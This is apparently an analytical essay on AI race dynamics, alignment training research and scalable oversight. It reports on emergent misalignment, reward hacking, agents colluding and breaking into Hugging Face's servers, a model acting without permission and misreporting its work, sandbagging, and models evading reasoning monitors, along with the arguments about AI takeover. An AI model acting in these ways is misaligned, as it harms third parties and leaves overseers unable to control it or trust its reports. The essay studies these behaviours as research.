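Some estimates measure how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones, rather than how far China lags behind the United States. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, but American companies publish some too, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. In October 2025 Epoch found that open models had taken about three months on average to match the best closed model on its general index of capabilities. Two months later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at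 four to eight months. An average over several years can differ from the gap at one moment, and results also depend on which tests the researchers use. The lag of open models is more relevant to how long a developer can control who uses a dangerous ability than to whether China would win a race.

### What could change the game

Legislators can make racing less rewarding by making developers who race liable for damages. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing is worth one point more than slowing, whatever the rival does. If the expected damages for racing were more than one point, slowing would always be the better choice. That could work between Anthropic and OpenAI, which answer to the same courts, but an American judge has little power over a company that does all its business in China.

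A danger that both sides recognise can have a similar effect. Suppose both believe that if either of them races, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 70% of 4 points, or 2.8, which is less than the 3 points each gets if both slow down. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but a developer still needs to be about 78% sure that its rival will slow down before slowing down is the better choice. If both put the danger at 50%, it needs to be only about 33% sure, so they need less trust in each other when both see a greater danger. But if only one side sees the danger, the other still expects to do better by racing.

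Information can build trust when it shows whether a rival is really slowing down, which is what a developer in a stag hunt needs to know. Armstrong and colleagues found otherwise because teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are, and so when to gamble. An inspector could confirm that a company had kept to its safety rules without revealing how good its unreleased models were.

A large lead gives the leader time to be careful, as in the model, and Anthropic's new policy depends on having one. But a large lead can also make the leader less interested in a deal. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Donald Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and did not want to share, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap between the two countries' models is much smaller, at six to seven months.

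An enforceable agreement can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose two players agree to slow down, which gives each of them 3 points a round. If one cheats, it gets 4 points in the first round, but the other then notices and races too, so the cheat gets only 2 points in each later round. After three rounds the cheat has 8 points instead of 9. But if a few months of secret racing were enough to win for good, the game would end before the other player could race in return. An agreement on superintelligence would therefore need inspectors who could detect cheating very quickly.

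### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about how fast to develop it. At their summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News quotes Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

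The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid on its own, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether somebody had sent it. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether a stolen model would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

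It isn't clear how many rounds the dialogue has had. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks shortly before the September summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese site UDN, counts these as the first round, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and reports that the next is set for 27 November. But in October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and its spokeswoman referred the question to other officials, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

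After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In its own account, China said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The US government has also not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

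Both governments have kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the new limits work, American developers' advantage in compute will grow beyond the 16 to 1 that IFP estimated. That would give Washington more room to slow down, but it would also give Beijing more reason to resent an agreement that froze the gap.

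Experts disagree about how America's current lead over China affects the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead makes him more willing to talk, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship now allows.

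Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December. In November, the American and Chinese militaries held two rounds of working talks, one on crisis communications and one on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. They had still not finished an agreement on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

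## How far can training decide what an AI system aims at?

A developer with no rivals would still have to make its systems pursue what it intended. Developers train a frontier model with examples and scores rather than writing its aims into code, and they infer its aims from what it does.

An aim here means an outcome that a system tends to bring about across many situations, including ones its developer didn't foresee. A system can have an aim without wanting anything the way a person does. Developers can't always infer a system's aim from its behaviour, because different aims often produce the same behaviour. For example, one coding agent might aim to write programs that work, while another aims to pass whatever tests its programs face. If the tests are good, both agents write working programs and earn full marks, so a developer can't tell from the scores which agent it has. The agents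 behave differently only when a test is faulty or a task is impossible.

### What the model learns from at each stage

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by giving a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the real next word, so the penalty falls from 1.6 to 0.2 as that probability rises from 20% to 80%. This rewards accurate prediction of any text, whether a safety manual or a novel about a murderous computer. Developers want the model to know about such novels, but it may also learn from them that AI systems behave like that computer, and behave that way itself when somebody tells it that it is an AI.

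Next, developers usually train the model on ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. Some developers get the ratings from another AI, which is cheaper. Either way, the model learns from a rater's opinion of an answer, which can differ from the answer's quality. A rater who can't check a medical claim may choose whichever answer sounds more confident. Most people also like to hear that they are right, so they may favor answers that agree with them.

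A small bias among raters can have a large effect on the model. The standard method also penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, with a weight called β. With perfect optimisation, training multiplies the model's odds of giving one answer rather than another by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β. Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over an equally accurate plain one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of flattery by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often would choose the flattering one about 98% of the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

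Written rules can make the ratings more consistent. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and researchers train it on the rewritten answers. An AI then rates further answers by the same principles. Deciding whose values the principles should express is a separate problem. Even if everyone agreed on the principles, the model would learn from an AI's interpretation of them. If the rating AI treats every disclaimer as a sign of honesty, the model will learn to add disclaimers.

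OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about its rules before it acts. Researchers first show a model the rules and collect examples in which it applies them well. They then train it to produce similar reasoning without being shown the rules, and reward answers that a grader judges to follow the rules. Researchers can inspect the written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, but a model could learn to cite the right rule while something else determines its action.

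### Evidence that training changes behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether stories about AI affect how a model behaves. They trained small models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and changed only the material about AI. Then they gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or protect its own goals against its developers' wishes. The table shows how often each model chose that action.

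| Material about AI in pretraining | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1% of the training data. They described situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of answers. The effect also survived later training. After Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same safety training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only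 in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The documents lowered average performance on capability tests by at most four percentage points.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than resisting temptation during a long task, and frontier models are far larger than the models tested. Surprisingly, after safety training, the model that had seen extra documents about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, but a developer would have had trouble predicting the result.

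In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to reduce covert actions in more capable models. A model takes a covert action when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. One test checked whether a model would give wrong answers on purpose after it found documents saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at chemistry. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules that forbade covert actions and required them to report conflicts openly. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

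The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising tests. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more after the training. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of a test, and more when they removed that awareness.

Test recognition alone could explain the drop in o3's rate from 13% to 0.4% only if the model recognised about 97% of the tests, assuming it behaved perfectly in those and exactly as before in the others. The training therefore probably had some real effect, though a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

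### When narrow training spreads

Training can also change much more than its designers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That model did not become broadly harmful, so the broader change evidently depended on what the flaws implied about the assistant, not on the flaws alone.

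Training a model to misbehave in one narrow area can make it misbehave generally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict this result. It also found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. This makes sense because "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about cars and good advice about everything else".

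Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from bad advice about health, law, car repair and several other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice, so filtering out only the worst training data may not prevent the effect. Rewarding a model for wrong answers also produced it, even though a reward is only a number and contains no examples of how a malicious assistant talks.

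Wang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. They found that a pattern they called a "toxic persona" became more active in all the misaligned models. When they strengthened this pattern in the original GPT-4o, it misbehaved, and when they suppressed it in the misaligned models, they behaved better. Some reasoning models wrote that they were playing a "bad boy". This suggests that the bad examples mostly brought out a character the model had already learned from its pretraining text. If so, that helps explain why Tice and colleagues could change so much with good examples.

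Another possible explanation is that further training wears away earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. The answers with the most downvotes caused the most misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some. Misalignment usually grew as the models fitted their narrow training data more closely, and changing the learning schedule did not prevent misalignment. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that loses some of its safety training may revert to characters it learned in pretraining.

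The spread is at least partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before the bad training to explain 20 to 50% of the variation in how harmful its later answers to different questions would be. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether such generalisation is surprising given how the original model represents the data. If researchers could make these predictions reliably, developers could check a dataset before training on it.

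It is less clear how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues ran a different experiment, so this doesn't refute their result, but it is a reason to repeat their experiment with matched answer lengths.

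Measurement has been a problem throughout. Many studies ask fewer than fifty questions and use an AI judge to score the answers, so the results depend on the judge, and a model that is merely confused can look malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) used 3,202 questions to test eight models, each trained on thirteen harmful datasets. It excluded questions from the same field as the training data and measured confusion separately. For twelve of the datasets, it also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and those models showed almost no misalignment, so the effect is probably real. However, models with nearly the same overall score misbehaved in quite different ways. A developer who tracked only that score could miss a rise in deception if another fault became rarer.

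### Reward hacking

Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and usually have software check the result. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the developer didn't intend. An early example was an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that reward hacking is a structural result of training capable models on imperfect measures of what people want. It reports tests of language models in simple grid worlds designed for safety research, where further reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not correct the failures. Grid worlds are very different from real workplaces, but researchers using them know exactly which behaviour they wanted.

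Whether hacking also leads to worse behaviour seems to depend on how the model learned it. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to hack real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Anthropic researchers found wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), including attempts to sabotage safety research. They largely prevented these effects by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting. The model still hacked, but it no longer learned to associate hacking with being untrustworthy. This resembles Betley and colleagues' result with the security class. The method gives developers an easy way to limit the damage from hacks they haven't found.

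### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

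Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, breaking into its servers between 11 and 13 July and obtaining some private data.

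OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. By the time of the attack, the agents already knew how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

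METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway because they expected it to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part. A few refused, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this, so "it wanted the reward" is too simple a description of their aims.

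OpenAI traced several of these habits to training. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got access to the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, and believes the unauthorised messages began as a generalisation of that training. Persistence, which customers value, added to the problem, because agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task.

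OpenAI describes the attack as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario". It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the test when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products. That is reassuring about those products, but it also means that the same model can be very safe in one setting and dangerous in another, so we can't determine its aims from a single test result.

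In its investigation, METR relied on error-prone AI agents to analyse most of the records and could not run the main model itself. Its remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's explanation of the cause has not been independently confirmed. METR wants future investigators to examine how such behaviour arises in training and to check whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

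OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards and changed what it rewards. Its graders increasingly assess how agents complete a task, and reward agents for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. New training tasks teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their permissions when they find a password.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

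The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from doing things nobody authorised. An agent that runs into an obstacle can report it or look for a way around it, and a reward for finishing the task favours the second unless the reward also depends on how the agent did it.

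OpenAI is keeping the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. It plans to look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Retraining like this is much cheaper than starting again, if the fault lies in the later stages of training.

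The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had raised similar concerns. AISI tested whether it would stay within its permissions during simulated cybersecurity work with OpenAI's usual safeguards turned off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unauthorised software supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in programs that others rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. In some runs, Astra continued after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was off limits.

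These figures don't show that OpenAI's models became steadily more willing to break rules, because completing such an attack takes skill and an earlier model might have tried and failed. AISI also noted that models may act differently if they notice that the targets are simulated. In the anti-scheming study, recognising a test made models behave better, but a model could also break rules more freely if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

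### What good behaviour in tests can prove

Optimists about alignment can point out that developers often change a model's behaviour easily. A small addition to the training data, a few hundred examples or a better set of instructions can have large effects. Developers also learn from failures. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, for instance, reached outside its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through testing before customers got the model, which would not have happened if the model had recognised every test and hidden the faults.

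On this view, developers should be able to trace failures to causes in the training, and fixing those causes should also improve behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. Each generation of models should break fewer rules even as it becomes more capable, and models should behave about as well in real use as in tests.

Pessimists reply that tests measure behaviour under test conditions, and that a system with bad aims might pass them too. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful aim, and a model without one passes your tests 95% of the time. If a harmful model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers your estimate to 2.6%. But if it can usually recognise the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers your estimate only to 19%.

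On the pessimistic view, scores will improve most on familiar tests, while serious failures keep turning up in circumstances nobody thought to test. More capable models should also recognise more tests, so their results could improve without the models becoming any safer. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

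The evidence so far partly supports each side. The improvements in the work of Tice and colleagues and in the anti-scheming study carried over to new questions and tests, as optimists would expect. But the Hugging Face attack came from a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and teamwork that OpenAI had not anticipated, and GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at staying within its limits as it got better at finishing its work. Developers can clearly use training to steer how a model behaves in situations they have anticipated, but there is much weaker evidence that they can choose its aims in all other situations.

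Better evidence would have to come from methods that a model can't fool just by behaving well in tests. Developers can compare a model's behavior in real use with its behavior in tests, as long as they can still understand what it is doing. They can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that an internal "toxic persona" feature sometimes became more active before a model's answers showed any misalignment, so it could serve as an early warning. *An Emergent Mirage*, however, found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, and a developer who relied on one such sign might miss a model that went wrong in a different way.

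## Will alignment methods work on systems more capable than people?

To train a model by reward, a developer needs a person or program that can tell good work from bad. It is easy to see whether an agent stayed inside its sandbox, but much harder to judge a proof that would take a mathematician a year to check, or a power grid redesign that no engineer fully understands. Training can amplify even small biases among raters, and people who can't follow the work will misjudge far more of it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the field of aligning smarter-than-human AI "scalable oversight".

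*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares the problem to hiring. Someone who knows nothing about a field can't reliably hire experts in it, because they can't tell experts from people who merely sound like them. Companies regularly get around this. Nobody at Boeing could design a whole airliner alone, but managers can look at an engineer's record, ask a second engineer, or have a wing loaded until it breaks. These checks work because people can usually find engineering flaws before they kill anyone. That may not be true of flaws in work on superintelligence.

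Some errors also can't be corrected. In 1982 engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars and accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna, and they never regained contact. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* mocks the idea that a space probe is safe because it has an antenna for receiving updates. Similarly, a developer could retrain a misaligned superintelligence only if the system still let them.

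### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Their argument has roughly six premises.

They start from the claim that companies will eventually be able to build superintelligence. Their reasons are that executives say they intend to build it, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics prevents machines from thinking better than human brains. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* guesses that current projects will instead produce systems that are superhuman only in some respects. That has become less certain since 2025, but nobody has built a superintelligence yet.

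Next, they argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals. A chess engine, for example, defends its queen because that helps it win. In another of their examples, retold in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server that its testers had forgotten to start. It found an open port elsewhere, started the server and finished the task. The Argument's reviewer objects that the book barely defends its further assumption that nobody could build a system that answers questions brilliantly but has no long-term goals. The reviewer concedes, though, that companies aren't limiting themselves to such a system.

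The third premise is that the goals will differ from the ones developers intended. Evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food. This gave people a taste for sweetness, and they later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find equally strange ways to satisfy whatever goals its training produced. Jakub Kraus replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that evolution had no engineer who could stop it, run clever tests and make changes. AI training does have such engineers, but they help only to the extent that they can recognise a bad result.

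They then argue that a system with other goals would destroy humanity without malice. People who clear a forest for farmland usually have nothing against the orangutans living there. One possible reply is that an AI with even a slight concern for people might spare them if doing so took few resources. People do keep some orangutans in reserves, but few would consider a similar arrangement a good future for humanity.

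The reviewers disagree about the fifth premise, that people would lose such a conflict. Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would block some routes to a takeover, cheap models could watch for signs of scheming, and billions of other AI agents might help resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents could collude. The attack on Hugging Face makes collusion between copies of one model easy to imagine, though systems from different companies might cooperate less. The Argument agrees with the book and compares plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds' plans for a cookie raid.

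Yudkowsky and Soares claim that developers would get only one try. An AI that people can safely test is too weak to kill everyone, so in their view testing it reveals little about one that could, much as testing a spacecraft on Earth reveals little about how it will work on Mars. Adler, reviewing their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* under the same title, calls this "one-strike-and-you're-out" and notes that they don't consider alignment impossible. Kraus doubts that the two kinds of AI are so sharply separated. If capability rises gradually, a system slightly too weak to take over might fail visibly, and developers could learn from it. But they would learn nothing from a system that behaved well until it had enough access to take over.

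Someone could find every premise convincing and still not be confident in the conclusion. If each of the six premises has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A 53% chance of extinction would still be terrifying, but it is far lower than the 99.5% chance of dying because of AI that Yudkowsky once gave a journalist for himself. To get 99.5% from six equally likely premises, each would have to be about 99.9% certain.

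In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 to 40% and recommends many partial measures at once. He asks how anyone can be so sure that present work, with help from AI and perhaps some extra time, won't be enough. Another commenter asks why anyone should be sure that it will be. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is sympathetic to the book's claim that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with techniques like today's, but objects that the book often drops the condition about techniques. That condition matters because techniques may improve before anyone builds a superintelligence.

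### Karnofsky's hopes

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* in 2023 that fairly ordinary measures might be enough. (He discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic.) He writes that aligning AI of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy or extremely hard. If supervisors rate its work so accurately that it can rarely gain by deceiving them, it may learn to do what they intend. Developers could then use huge numbers of these systems for alignment research, computer security and monitoring other AIs before anyone built something much more capable.

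Karnofsky agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI with the wrong aims could defeat humanity. They differ mainly over whether AI will outgrow its supervisors before they have safe human-level systems to help them. Karnofsky thinks this is plausible but has seen no reason to put the chance above 50%. Even if only months separate human-level AI from far more capable AI, he thinks a large automated workforce could get a lot done in that time. He also doubts that human-level AI must have ambitious aims of its own, or that a few misaligned AIs would defeat a much larger number of aligned ones.

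AI systems now do useful alignment research and have not taken over, which supports the case Karnofsky made in 2023. But developers have since moved toward a kind of training he considered more dangerous, which weakens it. When he wrote, the best models had learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little training by reward. Developers now reward agents for the results of long tasks, which gives the agents far more opportunities to score well by cheating.

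### Helping a weaker judge

Debate is one of the main proposals for scalable oversight. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person decides who won. Proponents hope that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, while the debaters could read and quote them. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help.

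The debaters in this experiment knew more than the judges but were not more intelligent. A judge can check a quotation but may not be able to follow either side of an argument about a new kind of mathematics. Two copies of a model might also do better by not pointing out each other's faults. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, so adding AIs does not automatically make the work safer.

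Decomposition divides a task into parts small enough for a person to check. An engineer who can't review a million lines of code might review one function at a time, with AI assistants summarising how the functions fit together. This works well for faults within a single part, but badly for a plan whose steps each look harmless and cause harm only in combination.

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the teacher will make mistakes, and tries to get the student to do better than the teacher. Researchers study it by letting a small model stand in for the human. They measure what share of the gap between the two models the student recovers:

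gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose a small model gets 60% of questions right, and a large one would get 90% if it were trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 81% after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered 70% of the gap. It can outperform the small model because it may have already learned how to do the task in pretraining, so the small model's answers mainly need to show which task is wanted. But a capable enough large model can also learn to predict the small model's mistakes.

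In April 2026 Anthropic let nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to do this. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that the copies recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while human researchers had recovered 23% in seven. The researchers could score these attempts only because they already had the correct answers, which nobody would have with a system that really was more capable than people.

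### Looking inside the model

If people can't judge a model's work, they may still be able to judge the model by studying its internal activity, as interpretability researchers do. For example, researchers can record that activity while the model reads statements they know to be true or false, train a simple program to tell the two apart, and then apply the program to statements they can't check. But for almost every statement used in training, whether it is true matches whether an educated person would believe it, so the program may have learned to detect what such a person would believe instead of what is true.

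In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained strong clues.

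Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help with interpretability but say that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. If developers keep retraining a model until its internals look safe, they may end up with one whose bad aims take a form they can't detect. Karnofsky mentions that interpretability evidence could also persuade people to adopt stricter standards, for example if it clearly showed that a model that seemed perfectly behaved was checking every situation for a chance to misbehave unnoticed.

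The easiest way to monitor models has been to read the reasoning they write before they act, but this is becoming less reliable. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, called it a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its system card reported a "substantial decrease" in how easily people could monitor the model through its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

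According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI measured how much incriminating information Astra's reasoning contained when the model misbehaved, in ordinary conditions and when testers encouraged it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol can, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, which suggests that Astra may be able to evade monitors mostly on tasks that need little reasoning.

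OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it instructed Astra to hide, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags depend partly on written reasoning, the lower count could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that monitors caught less of its misbehaviour. If they had caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would have halved even if both models misbehaved equally often.

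OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times before producing each word. This lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

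### AI as alignment researcher

Some alignment research now runs with little human involvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared its score with the others.

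Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed, taking the geometric mean across three to five tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so agents had to improve behaviour on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

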